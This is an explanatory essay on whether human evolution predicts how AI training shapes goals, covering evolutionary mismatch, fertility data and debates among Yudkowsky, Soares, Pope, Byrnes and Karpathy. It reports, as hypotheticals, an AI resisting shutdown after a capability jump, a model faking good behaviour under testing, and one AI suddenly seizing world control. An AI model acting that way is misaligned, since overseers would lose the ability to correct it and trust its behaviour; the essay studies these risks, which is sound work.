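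Fear of snakes fits Turner's argument, though it is one of several human tendencies that look like counterexamples. Many people fear snakes without ever having met a dangerous one, and psychologists used to suppose that this fear was innate. More recent work suggests that people inherit a tendency to notice snake-like shapes, which makes it easier to learn to fear them. An innate visual circuit can detect such shapes, so this case is consistent with the argument.

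Incest aversion seems harder to explain, because people can't perceive kinship directly. The usual explanation is the Westermarck effect, in which people feel little attraction to those they lived with closely as small children. Childhood familiarity is a usable sign of kinship, and responding to it doesn't require a concept of a sibling. The rule should fail for siblings who grow up apart, and they are sometimes attracted to each other.

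Mate choice is the best case against Turner. Sexual preferences appear years after birth, when the brain is full of learned concepts, and they are fairly reliably directed at other people. One critic took this as proof that genes can locate a concept, though with some errors. Another suggested a mechanism: crude innate detectors for faces, body shapes and signs of interest respond first, and the learned concept then takes over. Chicks become attached to their mothers in much this way. The errors support the second explanation, since people are also attracted to photographs and drawings, which share the cues but are not potential mates.

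Fear of death, Turner's own example, may not need to be hardwired, because anyone who wants anything at all has a reason to avoid dying. A critic proposed that genes could identify death by a combination of signs, such as that it follows pain and illness and resembles dreamless sleep, but small children have to learn that death is not a long sleep.

A more general objection is that animals had circuits regulating hunger and alarm long before they had a cortex, and the cortex learns to predict these bodily states. A person who sees a stranger with a knife feels alarm, and soon learns to avoid such strangers. Learning connects the concept to the innate circuit, so the genes don't have to specify where the concept is. Turner agreed that the older circuits deserved more attention, but doubted that they give genes access to abstract ideas. He put the chance that genes directly access several such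 ideas at about 3 per cent.

Turner and his critics disagree less than it seems. The critics show that genes can reliably make people care about something abstract. In each of their examples, though, the inherited part responds to a sight, a smell, a familiar companion or a state of the body, and mistakes occur where that cue is misleading. Turner's argument holds against the idea that genes can specify a concept directly, but it gives no reason to doubt that selection could make parents love their children.

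*The heritability of human values* uses evidence from behaviour genetics to argue against the broader theory that Turner developed with Quintin Pope. But heritable values are compatible with Turner's argument. If one person inherits a stronger response to novelty than another, the two may differ as adults in how much they value travel or science, even though no gene refers to either. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guesses that describing the innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions.

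Inclusive fitness is a much harder target for an innate reward than any of these. Genes could attach a reward to a child's face and smell, or to a sibling's familiarity. They had nothing to attach one to for inclusive fitness, because it is a weighted count of offspring, which has no appearance and produces no bodily state, and no one had formed the concept until the twentieth century.

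## Do humans want what natural selection selected for?

Biologists have had the concept of inclusive fitness since 1964, but very few people who learn about it decide to maximise it. They go on wanting food, safety, sex, friends and often children, and they give up possible descendants for a career or a quiet house. Hardly anyone in the debate about AI disputes this. They disagree about how far human desires have diverged from what selection favoured, and how much we can learn about other minds from this one case.

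### Executing adaptations

Biologists used to model animals as if each one were trying to maximise its inclusive fitness, though few believed that animals decide this way. According to a reader's comment on Nate Soares's essay *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, replaced this model in the late 1980s. They proposed that a mind consists of many specialised adaptations, each dealing with one thing that used to correlate with fitness, such as food, mates or kin. An organism executes these adaptations without working out which action would leave the most descendants.

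*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions experiments in which beavers plugged holes when they heard running water but ignored visible leaks that people had silenced. Plugging noisy holes kept dams in repair as long as every leak made a noise, but an animal that wanted an intact dam would have looked for holes.

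This view predicts that behaviour will suit the surroundings in which an adaptation evolved and may misfire in new ones. Psychologists call such a misfire an evolutionary mismatch.

### Squirrels, sweetness and contraception

Chapter 4 of the book, "You Don't Get What You Train For", applies the idea to AI. The first of several cases in the supplement is about squirrels. Squirrels that hid nuts were more likely to survive the winter and mate in spring, so selection favoured hiding nuts. A squirrel probably doesn't know this and hides nuts because it feels an urge to. If food is plentiful all winter, as in a garden where someone feeds the squirrels, the urge remains but hiding nuts no longer helps them survive.

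Yudkowsky and Soares also explain why selection did not produce a squirrel that wants descendants and stores nuts as part of a plan. Such a squirrel might do better, since it could choose hiding places it would remember. The few existing studies suggest that squirrels recover less than about 30 per cent of the nuts they hide. But such planning requires a brain that understands winter, hunger and mating, and the ancestors of squirrels had to survive winters long before any of them had a brain like that. An urge to bury nuts was a much smaller change to an existing brain.

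Selection favoured eating nutritious food, and in our ancestors' surroundings sweet food was usually nutritious. Genes could connect a taste to the brain's existing reward system far more easily than they could supply a concept of nutrition. People therefore want sweetness, and they kept wanting it after they learned to make food sweeter than anything their ancestors ate. Eating only the tastiest food now makes a person less healthy and less likely to have children.

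The book also uses sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories, as an example of a desire that nobody could have predicted. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* objects that sucralose may bring people closer to what selection favours. Where food is plentiful, too much sugar harms health and fertility, and a harmless substitute reduces the damage. People also haven't developed a boundless appetite for sucralose. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that the preferences of living things are mostly quite ordinary; for example, people like ice cream but not jet fuel. These are fair points about the size of the gap between what people want and what selection favours, but they don't change how the gap arises, because someone who sweetens coffee with sucralose still wants the taste.

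Contraception is the case that writers on AI cite most. Selection favoured leaving descendants, and for most of history a desire for sex and affection for children were enough to produce them. Contraception lets people have sex without pregnancy. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky stresses that the link between human desires and reproduction broke late. By his reckoning, farming began some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise of modern humans and left the link intact, and a rapid burst of technology near the end broke it.

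That timing is open to question. Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher who disagrees with Yudkowsky, points out in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that devices resembling condoms are at least 5,000 years old and many earlier peoples knew of herbal methods. Sotala, in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, notes that infanticide is much older than contraception, and that family size tends to follow the economic value of children. Births per woman also fell across much of Europe in the late nineteenth century, decades before the contraceptive pill. Contraception made small families easier to achieve, but people also had to want them. One reason may be that most children now survive and each is expensive to raise, so parents who love their children may choose to do a great deal for two rather than a little for six. In that case, parental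 love has diverged from fitness as much as lust has.

### From examples to a rule

A few mismatches would not be alarming by themselves. *AGI Ruin* argues that they are what we should expect whenever selection or training produces a general intelligence. Its argument has four main steps:

1. Optimising a system for a criterion, however exact, does not put that criterion into the system as its goal. Many different goals produce equally good behaviour in the conditions of training.
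2. A real search has limited time and takes the first solution that works. The first ones it finds will pursue something other than the criterion.
3. Experience corrects false beliefs but not unintended goals. A hunter who is wrong about where deer drink goes hungry and learns better. A hunter who would rather carve wood than raise a fifth child has made no mistake that the world will point out.
4. As a mind becomes more capable, its skills will therefore carry over to new situations much better than its fit with the original criterion does.

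The argument depends mostly on the second step, which the squirrel example supports. If creatures need working drives before they can plan, selection will give them drives first, and the planning ability that comes later will serve those drives. Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent will behave similarly, because it too strengthens whatever produces better results soonest. Their second reason would apply even if training produced only far-sighted planners. Examples of helpful answers fit both the goal of helping people and the goal of getting people to say they were helped, so the examples cannot determine which goal a model acquires.

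Soares uses thought experiments to argue that people don't want fitness deep down. Suppose a surgeon offered to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that chose safe, well-stocked places to live more reliably, and to adjust your attractiveness so that you lost nothing with potential mates. Or suppose someone offered to kill you and use your atoms to build a machine that spread your genes as effectively as those atoms could. A being that wanted only inclusive fitness would consider the second offer about the best imaginable, but most people find it horrible.

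Soares also asks whether parents would stop loving their children if the children moved into silicon bodies with no genome. This is a weaker test, because children who kept their parents' traits in silicon would still be passing those traits on, which is close to what selection favours. Adoption is a better example, since adoptive parents love children who have inherited nothing from them.

### How many children people have

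The human population passed 8 billion in 2022, and the United Nations projected in 2024 that it would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. *A lot of people want kids*, another supplement to the book, reports that births per woman fell in every region between 1950 and 2023, from three or four to two or fewer in the most industrialised regions. The population could still grow because far more children lived to become parents.

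| | Children per woman |
|---|---|
| World, 1950 | about 5 |
| World, 2024 | 2.25 |
| United States, 2023 | 1.6 |
| South Korea, 2024 | 0.75 |
| Needed to keep a population steady where few children die | 2.1 |
| Hutterites in North America, mid-twentieth century | about 10 |

The Hutterites are a farming community whose religion forbade contraception. The size of their families shows roughly how many children healthy women can have when they marry fairly young and do not limit births. By that standard, women in the United States now have about a sixth as many children as they could.

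Some of this shortfall is unwanted. When the polling company Gallup asked Americans in 2023 how many children a family should ideally have, the average answer was 2.7, about one more than American women have. The question was about families in general, so it may overstate what people want for themselves. In a 2025 survey of 14 countries by the United Nations Population Fund, about one adult in five expected to have fewer or more children than they wanted, and many blamed money. Better circumstances would raise birth rates somewhat, but even the ideal of 2.7 children is only about a quarter of the number in a Hutterite family.

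In 2012, Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested whether having a few well-educated children leads to more descendants in the long run, because those children go on to have more children of their own. They used records of people born in the Swedish city of Uppsala between 1915 and 1929, and of their descendants. Growing up in a small family led to more education and higher income, an advantage that lasted for generations, but not to more descendants. People who had more children also had more grandchildren and great-grandchildren, so the parents of small families were giving up fitness for prosperity.

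Sperm donation is an even clearer case, because a donor can have biological children without raising them. British rules allow one donor's sperm to create children for up to ten families. Yet sperm and egg banks have to pay donors, as Yudkowsky and Soares observe. If men wanted above all to spread their genes, they would pay to donate, and clinics would have waiting lists of donors. People compete much harder for promotions and places at famous universities than for the chance to donate. Most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children, although they had the power to.

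There are exceptions. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a published dialogue with a critic, Cannell mentions men who go to great lengths to donate sperm for little or no money, and some who have broken the law to do it, such as Cline, a fertility doctor who secretly used his own sperm on patients. The critic agrees that these men are exceptions, as are women who freely choose to have a dozen children, but thinks such people are rare.

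If a tendency to want many children is heritable, selection should make it more common. Suppose one person in a thousand has such a tendency, always passes it on, and has three children for every two that others have. The tendency would spread to half the population in about 17 generations, or some 450 years. Real traits are inherited much less reliably. In 2016 the economist Jonathan Beauchamp measured selection in Americans born between 1931 and 1953, and found that people with gene variants associated with more schooling had slightly fewer children. He estimated that this reduced education by about six weeks per generation, far less than the years of schooling that social change has added. Culture can also reverse the process. A high-fertility community grows only if its children stay in it or keep its habits, and birth rates have fallen in most communities that became richer.

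### The case that humans turned out well

Cannell thinks these figures measure the wrong thing and that human evolution should be judged by its overall result. He considers it an enormous success by that standard, because humans outnumber a typical species of great ape by more than 10,000 to one. That is about right for chimpanzees, of which at most about 300,000 live in the wild, or one for every 27,000 people. He also argues that if intelligence usually destroyed a species' interest in reproducing, we should find the ruins of earlier civilisations whose builders became intelligent and stopped having children, but he knows of none.

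Individual failures don't trouble him, because in many species only a small fraction of individuals ever breed. He also thinks a brain that runs on 20 watts could never calculate how each action affects its genes, so a set of proxies is the best design available. Singh and colleagues' experiments, in which a bird needed a reward for novelty, support this second view.

One objection is that selection does not favour large populations. A gene that helps its carriers and harms everyone else can spread even while the species shrinks, as in Sotala's example of trees and bushes. Cannell replies that humans score well on any reasonable measure, so the choice of measure matters little.

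His critic in the dialogue makes a better objection. People developed farming and medicine for their own reasons, and a larger population was a side effect. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power, so a species with goals unrelated to reproduction might also multiply for a while. To find out what people want, we have to look at what they do when they are able to choose, and they choose to have fewer children. Cannell answers that "for a while" assumes a future decline that has not happened yet. The population has not declined, but births per woman have already fallen.

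Selection has no plans or preferences about the distant future, so after the dialogue the critic no longer thinks humans can be misaligned with it in the way an AI might be misaligned with its developers. The critic now uses "selection-misaligned" for the narrower case in which a process selects strongly for one thing and produces a planner that pursues another.

Cannell acknowledges that his reading also has a limit, because humanity did well as a large population, in which people who wanted no children were balanced by others who wanted several. If a single AI system suddenly gained control of the world, there would be no such averaging. He compares this to one medieval person acquiring overwhelming magical powers, and puts the chance that human reproduction would still do reasonably well in that case at 50 to 90 per cent. He considers a sudden takeover unlikely, but agrees that those odds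 would be frightening.

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, goes further than Cannell in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* She suggests that natural selection in its broadest sense favours whatever keeps existing, whether genes, ideas or rocks at the bottom of a hill. People may one day settle other galaxies, which would be a great success by that standard. Several readers objected that this amounts to group selection, and one pointed out that the Price equation has no term for total existence. Another noted that a system with almost any goal has reason to survive and expand. An AI that did so would meet Grace's standard without doing anything its developers wanted.

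In a post, dx26, who credits Grace with a similar idea, argues that people in modern cities live very differently from their ancestors but still want to eat, stay alive, find partners and, in most cases, have children. On this view, human motives have carried over quite well, and an AI system might keep most of what its training rewarded. One reply is that fitness requires both surviving and having children, and people have become extremely good at the first but are getting worse at the second, which looks easier. A system that kept only half of what its developers intended could still be dangerous, depending on which half it lost.

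In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the optimist argues that the answer depends on how we describe what was selected for, much as Sotala did with the moth breeder. If farmers breed cows for milk and not for "fitness", then selection bred humans to mate, hunt, gather, make allies and avoid disease. Described this way, people want much of what they were selected for. The optimist adds that an alien who studied early humans could have predicted that their descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun. Predictability matters more to an engineer than whether the goals match the selection criterion, because an engineer who can foresee a mismatch can change the training.

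The January 2026 essay *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that most people want there to be future people who resemble them, and that this amounts to wanting to spread their genes. It also questions whether a stronger desire for children would have produced more of them. People who spent less effort on reproduction had more time for their communities and for understanding the world, and that may have led to industry and the population boom. No one can rerun history to check this, but one commenter replied that present reproduction is easy to measure and is "way better than chance but way worse than the optimum".

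The essay seems right that many people want something close to what selection favours. But they want a moderate amount of it, while selection favours more surviving descendants no matter how many a person already has. Someone who stops after two children has satisfied a desire for a family.

### One species as evidence

This could support a weak or a strong conclusion. The weak one is that selecting for something can produce a mind that does not aim at it. Humans are an example, and one example is enough to prove it. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this. The strong conclusion is that selection or training usually produces such a mind, so developers should expect it by default.

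The strong conclusion depends on the second step of Yudkowsky's argument, that the first workable solutions a search finds will pursue something other than the criterion. Yudkowsky says there are deep theoretical reasons to believe this, and also cites what happened "in the only case we know about". Soares also argues that if an AI system valued goodness only as much as people value inclusive fitness, the future would not be very good. This requires the further premise that small differences between goals grow into large ones when a powerful system pursues them. He treats that premise as separate and more open to argument.

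A single case is poor evidence of how often something happens. Suppose you think it equally likely that processes of this kind produce mismatched goals 90 per cent of the time or 30 per cent of the time. Seeing one mismatch should raise your confidence in the higher rate from 50 to 75 per cent, because a mismatch is three times as likely at that rate. A second independent case would raise it to 90 per cent, but there isn't one. The 8 billion people alive today don't count as separate cases, because they all share one evolutionary history.

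Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, makes this point when he lists human evolution among the weak evidence about AI risk. He calls it a single data point that differs from AI development in many important ways. One difference affects the second step directly. Pope argues in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* that selection never had a chance to favour people who valued inclusive fitness. None of our ancestors had the concept, so they could not differ in how much they valued it, and selection cannot act on a trait that does not vary. Human history therefore shows what happens when the intended goal is unavailable, but it gives no indication of how often a search would pass over that goal if it were available. In judging how training shapes values, Pope gave about 4 per cent of the weight to human evolution and 60 per cent to how individual people learn their values. He later gave more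 weight to results from machine learning itself.

Animal breeding provides more cases, with some supporting each side. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* mentions loyal dogs and meaty livestock. The pessimist mentions insects that began to eat one another's larvae after researchers selected them for small populations, and hens that became bullies after being selected for laying more eggs than their neighbours. The insects and hens met the criterion in a way the breeders had not foreseen. They are better examples of a badly chosen criterion than of a mind that ended up with a different goal, and none of these animals is a general intelligence.

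Garfinkel also doubts that the human case should worry us as people suppose. If selection had produced people who cared only about preserving their genes, the analogy would suggest that training produces AI systems that care only about preserving their own parameters. Such systems would have obvious reasons to resist being changed. That would be more alarming than what we observe, so the fact that humans care about other things is hardly a reason for greater alarm. One reply was that the worry never depended on humans, because many goals fit the same trained behaviour. Someone who already accepts this learns little more from evolution.

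Garfinkel suggests looking at particular human motives instead, such as those around killing. Random violence usually ended badly for the perpetrator, though by high estimates there was about one killing for every four of our ancestors. Most people today have a strong aversion to murder and will give up a lot to avoid committing it. However, the aversion gives way under strong enough incentives, a small minority hardly feel it, and it seems weaker for methods our ancestors never used, such as drone strikes. Garfinkel gives human evolution a B minus as a guide to whether training AI systems against violence would make them avoid it. The reply to him argued that even this grade is too generous, unless AI systems are trained in situations much like those our ancestors faced.

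## Which part of AI training corresponds to evolution?

No stage of AI training corresponds exactly to evolution. Like evolution, training starts from something with no abilities, but it shapes behaviour directly, as learning within a lifetime does. Researchers have matched AI training to evolution in at least four ways, and their expectations of AI depend on which match they choose.

| Training compared with | What changes | What carries over to the next round | Who can inspect and correct the result | What to expect of AI |
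|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Genes in animals, weights in AI | Genes, but nothing an animal learned; in AI, every weight | Nobody in nature; in AI, developers, as far as they understand the model | Unintended goals that are hard to predict |
| A lifetime of learning (Byrnes, Pope) | Connections in a brain, weights in AI | Memories and habits, until death; in AI, every weight | Parents and teachers; in AI, developers, who can also change the rewards | Goals that grow out of whatever earned reward |
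| Natural selection, for pretraining only (Karpathy) | The starting point for later learning | Genes; in AI, the pretrained weights | Nobody in nature; in AI, developers, who can test a model before the next stage | Abilities copied from people, weaker where people have written little |
| Selective breeding | Traits that people choose | The genes of chosen animals; in AI, every weight | Breeders, who judge by behaviour; in AI, developers, who can also look inside | Mostly the behaviour that people select, with side effects |

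### Training as natural selection

Yudkowsky and Soares compare gradient descent with natural selection because both blindly adjust a system's inner parameters until its outward behaviour meets some requirement, but they don't think the match is close. Besides the genomic bottleneck, they point out in a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that a language model learns to predict human text, whereas our ancestors had to find mates and allies in small bands. Natural selection can also produce entirely new ways of building a body, while gradient descent only sets the parameters of a structure that engineers have fixed.

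That structure limits how long a chain of reasoning a model can complete before it produces its next token. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, has 126 layers that each perform about four operations in sequence, so it takes at most about 500 steps per token, though it does billions of calculations in parallel at each step. Yudkowsky and Soares guessed that the models of 2024 compensated with an enormous number of fairly shallow patterns. A model can get past the limit by writing out its reasoning and rereading it, and they accepted that the models of 2025 seemed less shallow.

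These differences don't reassure them, because they think the differences make an AI system less like a person without making it more like what its developers want. They think that a second run of evolution, starting from something like a jellyfish, would almost certainly not produce human friendship again. Replacing natural selection with a different process, and tribal life with a pile of text, should make it even less likely. A model may become very good at predicting what people say about betraying a friend without feeling friendship itself, just as someone can learn to predict what drunk people say without drinking.

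This is a good answer to anyone who expects kindness to appear in AI by itself because it appeared in people, but a weaker one to developers who reward considerate behaviour directly, which nobody did for our ancestors. Defenders of the comparison reply that control over every weight does not rule out the danger, which lies in how a system behaves in situations its training never covered. Some add that they use evolution only to draw attention to this possibility, and that people who have noticed it can set evolution aside and study training itself. That is a reasonable use of an analogy, but it means giving up any claim that human history is evidence of how likely the bad outcome is.

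### Training as a lifetime

Byrnes puts the engineers in evolution's place. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he lists three things that would have to be true for training to play the part of evolution:

1. An automated outer process searches for an inner algorithm.
2. The outer process does most of the real design work, so people do not understand how the result operates.
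3. The inner algorithm is intelligent by itself, without further help from the outer process.

Human evolution met all three conditions. For instance, a person asked a hard question does not need to wait for more generations of selection before answering. Byrnes predicted in 2021 that nobody would build artificial general intelligence in a way that met all three.

One of Byrnes's reasons was the history of engineering. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they did not produce generations of gliders and keep the best fliers. Another reason was that people had invented and written every well-known learning algorithm themselves. Byrnes explained this by arguing that automated search works best for things that are complicated but quick to test. An image classifier has to capture what trucks look like from every side, which nobody could write down, and a computer can test it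 thousands of times a second. A learning algorithm, by contrast, rests on a few general principles, and a single test can occupy a supercomputer for weeks.

Byrnes therefore expected engineers to write both the learning algorithm and the rewards, and the AI system to keep learning while in use. He thought the system would need to be able to revise what it knows, as people do. For example, someone who reads that demand falls when prices rise, and then that minimum wages often do not cause unemployment, can work out how both might be true and build on the answer for years.

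Language models fit this forecast only in part. Engineers write the training code, but a finished model can also learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, using a procedure that gradient descent produced and nobody designed. Byrnes acknowledged this about GPT-3 but doubted that learning of that kind would be enough for general intelligence. Models have since become far more capable, and their developers normally keep the weights fixed after release, so the second and third conditions look closer to the truth than they did in 2021.

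Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, uses the same mapping to reinterpret the human case. In the motivation argument, our ancestors' surroundings correspond to training, and modern cities correspond to the unfamiliar environment where the trained system is later used. Pope objects that nobody alive today grew up in the ancestral environment. A brain learns throughout life, so a hunter-gatherer and a modern office worker are the results of two training runs with different data. The difference between them therefore does not show what happens when one trained system moves to a new environment.

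This objection weakens human evolution as evidence about that kind of failure, but does not make the failure less likely in AI. Models do meet situations that their training never covered, and with fixed weights they can adjust less than a person could. Individual people who moved from one setting to another are better evidence of how models will cope. People who grew up loving dogs seldom stop caring about them when they become rich or powerful. Most people also don't want their brain's reward signal for its own sake. Few, for example, would press a button that gave them endless pleasure and killed a relative.

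Such cases suggest that a learner keeps caring about the things that used to bring reward. That is more encouraging than the case of contraception, but the danger remains. Children often grow up to want things that their parents never intended, and parents cannot rewire a child's sense of what is pleasant. Developers can change a model's rewards and repeat its "childhood" as often as they can afford, but first they have to notice that something went wrong. Byrnes expected very difficult problems with a system's goals under either mapping and had no idea which would be safer.

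### Pretraining as crude evolution

Andrej Karpathy compares pretraining to evolution and the rest of training to learning within a lifetime. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he called pretraining "crappy evolution". A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, too soon to have learned how by trial and error, because evolution built in the ability over millions of years. Engineers cannot rerun evolution, so they train models to imitate text from the internet, which gives the models enough built-in ability for reinforcement learning to improve. Karpathy describes the results as ghosts or spirits rather than animals, because they mimic people and never had bodies.

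His own experience supports the need for a starting point. In OpenAI's early years, he worked on a program that was supposed to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It started with no knowledge and pressed keys more or less at random, so it almost never earned a reward and had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now successfully train programs to do the same work by starting from a language model.

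Patel objected that pretraining gives a model knowledge, whereas evolution gave us a way of acquiring it. Given the genomic bottleneck, the genome must contain something closer to a learning algorithm. Karpathy largely agreed, and replied that during pretraining a model both picks up facts and develops general procedures, including the ability to learn from its prompt. He would like to keep the procedures and remove many of the facts, because he suspects that models rely too much on memory and do badly on tasks unlike anything on the internet.

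Learning from a prompt, the possible counterpart of learning within a lifetime, works very differently from pretraining. Patel compared how much information a model stores per token in each case. A version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights have room for only about 0.07 bits per token. When the same model reads a prompt, it stores about 320 kilobytes of temporary data per token, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy likened the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the temporary data to what a person has in mind at the moment. The figures measure storage space, not useful knowledge, but they help explain why a model answers questions about a chapter much better when the chapter is in its prompt.

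Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, disputes the claim that evolution provides no knowledge. He thinks it provides a lot, or at least the seeds of it, in remarkably few bits. He also doubts that anyone can separate intelligence from knowledge. He thinks a version of himself that was equally quick but knew far less would be rather dumb in practice, as young people can be.

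The evidence from animals favours Mowshowitz on the first point. Deer mice inherit the shape of their burrows, and chicks hatch with a preference for things that look like a hen. Patel is right about most of what an adult knows, since no gene contains a word of any language. Pretraining supplies the words, along with arguments, recipes and proofs that took people thousands of years to produce. It is therefore more a way to reuse what evolution and human culture have already made than a version of evolution that needs fewer resources.

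This makes Karpathy's mapping the best guide to what models are able to do. It explains why they do well at tasks people have often described in writing, and why reinforcement learning improves them quickly afterwards. It is less helpful for understanding their goals. The motives a model encounters in pretraining are those of the people who wrote the text. To imitate a kind person, the model needs a description of kindness, but it doesn't necessarily need to be kind, just as Yudkowsky and Soares point out that predicting what drunk people say doesn't require being drunk.

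### Training as selective breeding

Developers choose the text, tasks and rewards used in AI training, whereas nobody decided what evolution should favour. Some people who reject the comparison with natural selection therefore suggest selective breeding instead. We judge dogs by whether they behave as their owners want, not by how many puppies they have. By the same reasoning, we should ask whether a model does what its developers were rewarding, not whether it wants to maximise its reward signal.

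The best-documented test of such selection began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev set out to breed tame foxes in Siberia. His colleague Lyudmila Trut described the method in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). Experimenters offered food to young foxes while trying to stroke them, and scored their reactions. They bred only from the friendliest, usually no more than 5 per cent of males and about 20 per cent of females, and did not train the animals, so that any change would come from the genes. The top score went to foxes that whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do. The share of foxes earning it rose from 18 per cent in the tenth generation to 35 per cent in the twentieth, and reached 70 to 80 per cent by the late 1990s, after 30 to 35 generations.

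The friendliness also carried over outside the test. In 2005, Brian Hare and colleagues reported that young foxes from the tame line followed human pointing to find hidden food about as well as puppies did, though nobody had selected them for it. Some of the foxes also had floppy ears or patches of white fur, which became famous as side effects of tameness. Kathryn Lord and colleagues disputed this in 2020, arguing that the founding foxes came from fur farms whose animals already had some of these features. The foxes became friendlier whether or not that argument is right.

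Dogs have a much longer and more mixed record. They split from wolves at least 15,000 years ago, and most are safe and affectionate with people they know. Yet American health officials have estimated that dogs bite about 4.5 million people a year in the United States. Some breeders also got the visible trait they selected for but caused serious faults by neglecting other traits. In a British survey published in 2010, more than 80 per cent of bulldog litters were born by caesarean section, largely because the breed's heads had become too big for its hips.

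AI developers have far more control than dog breeders in some respects. Breeders can change only a dog's genes, which then affect how it learns, so even a friendly breed needs the right upbringing. Daniel Freedman, John King and Orville Elliot reported in 1961 that puppies that had no contact with people in their first 14 weeks remained afraid of them. Gradient descent changes the behaviour itself after every batch of examples, without waiting for a useful mutation. A modern model can also represent an idea such as "what the user would want on reflection", whereas a dog genome contains nothing like that.

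Breeders had two advantages, however. First, wolves already lived in families and cooperated, so breeders could redirect social instincts that natural selection had built. A network of random weights has no such instincts, and it is uncertain whether pretraining supplies a working substitute. Second, foxes could not work out that experimenters were breeding the friendly ones, so they could not fake friendliness in order to be chosen. A capable model can understand what its developers are looking for, which makes good behaviour during a test weaker evidence about its motives.

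Dogs have also never been more capable than their owners. A far more intelligent dog might love people and still change their lives for the worse, or decide it would be happier with a different sort of owner. Breeding is therefore some evidence that selection can produce the behaviour people want, but only in animals that people could always observe, restrain and replace.

### The sharp left turn

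The choice between mappings matters most in a dispute about sudden jumps in AI ability. Human brains have changed little in 100,000 years, yet in that time people went from stone tools to spacecraft. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted that AI would at some point make a similar jump, a "sharp left turn". A system would begin to work well in fields far from anything in its training, such as biotechnology, just as people reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. Other animals could not match what humans learned to do, and human aircraft now fly faster and higher than any bird and carry more weight.

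Soares mainly worried that the system's good behaviour would not last once its abilities jumped. He imagined a company whose AI follows instructions in video games, lets its operators switch it off and answers moral questions correctly. The company concludes that the problem was easy. Then the system's abilities increase sharply, and it starts to resist being switched off, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if it keeps running. Soares's explanation, similar to Yudkowsky's in *AGI Ruin*, is that the world corrects mistaken beliefs but not unintended goals, so what a system aims for remains a "free parameter".

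He stressed that the jump does not require AI systems to redesign themselves, since people made it without being able to alter their own brains. He also warned that good results before the jump would not change his mind, and that sceptics might therefore remain sceptical until it was too late. He found this inconvenient, and it also makes the theory hard to test.

Pope thinks that human progress jumped because people began to teach their children what they had learned, a cause that does not apply to AI. Most animals lose nearly everything they learn when they die, and only their genes reach the next generation. Pope supposes that a brain makes two updates a second, or over a billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one in the same time. Even if teaching preserved only one part in 10,000 of that learning, culture would gather information about 100,000 times as fast as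 genes.

AI developers do not waste learning on that scale. They put most of their computing power into one large run, in which every step builds on the one before. They start each new model more or less afresh, but if each takes ten times as much computation as its predecessor, all the earlier models together took only about 11 per cent as much as the newest. Saving all their learning would therefore bring a modest gain. Pope argues that to repeat the human jump, a developer would have to build a learner whose goals had nothing to do with human aims, give it about a billion times as much computation as the process supervising it, and let it run unwatched. Researchers have tried training with one learning loop inside another, and found no benefit from anything close to that imbalance. MAML, for example, used 10 to 40 times as much computation in its inner loop as in its outer loop, and a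 later study got similar results with almost no inner-loop computation.

Critics listed other causes of human progress, such as living on land and paying attention to one another. Pope replied that these may all have been necessary, but that a jump still required a huge stock of unused learning, which AI development lacks. He thinks AI could still advance very quickly by doing AI research or by gathering its own data, for instance through rapid biological experiments. But he expects both routes to be less abrupt than the rise of culture and to leave room for experiments along the way.

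Patel put Pope's argument to Karpathy, saying that AI training passes on culture automatically because models can learn from the same text and from one another. Karpathy only partly agreed. He said that people write books for other people, who are inspired or shocked by them and write more books. He saw no equivalent among language models in October 2025, and compared even the best of them to gifted children with perfect memories.

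### What Pope's account leaves out

Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) makes Karpathy's doubt more precise. Science, like evolution, needs three things: new ideas that pass from one person to another, a way to select the good ones, and later ideas that build on earlier ones. Byrnes thinks that Pope explained the first and neglected the other two. A model that can absorb everything in a library may not be able to write new books worth reading.

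He illustrates the rest with a group of mathematicians who spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although they received no new data. Computers can do something similar in chess or formal proof, where a program can check infallibly whether they have succeeded. The mathematicians need no such program, because they can tell whether an idea makes sense, and this judgement improves with practice. People use the same ability in law, business and military strategy, where no infallible check exists.

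In January 2025, Byrnes thought that the released models lacked the full combination. A model might notice a mistake in the middle of a task, but it could not permanently correct what it believed. Claude's part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, has since shown that a model's new ideas can go far beyond existing knowledge, though in a field where a computer can check each step. Models have also made progress on accumulation. Epoch AI has a test in which models play a complex board game repeatedly, and in July 2026 *The Epoch Brief* reported that they struggled to learn from experience. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, has since found that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 improve substantially over ten games. Improving over ten games is far less than building up a science,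 but it shows that models have begun to gain an ability they lacked, without a sudden leap in their other abilities.

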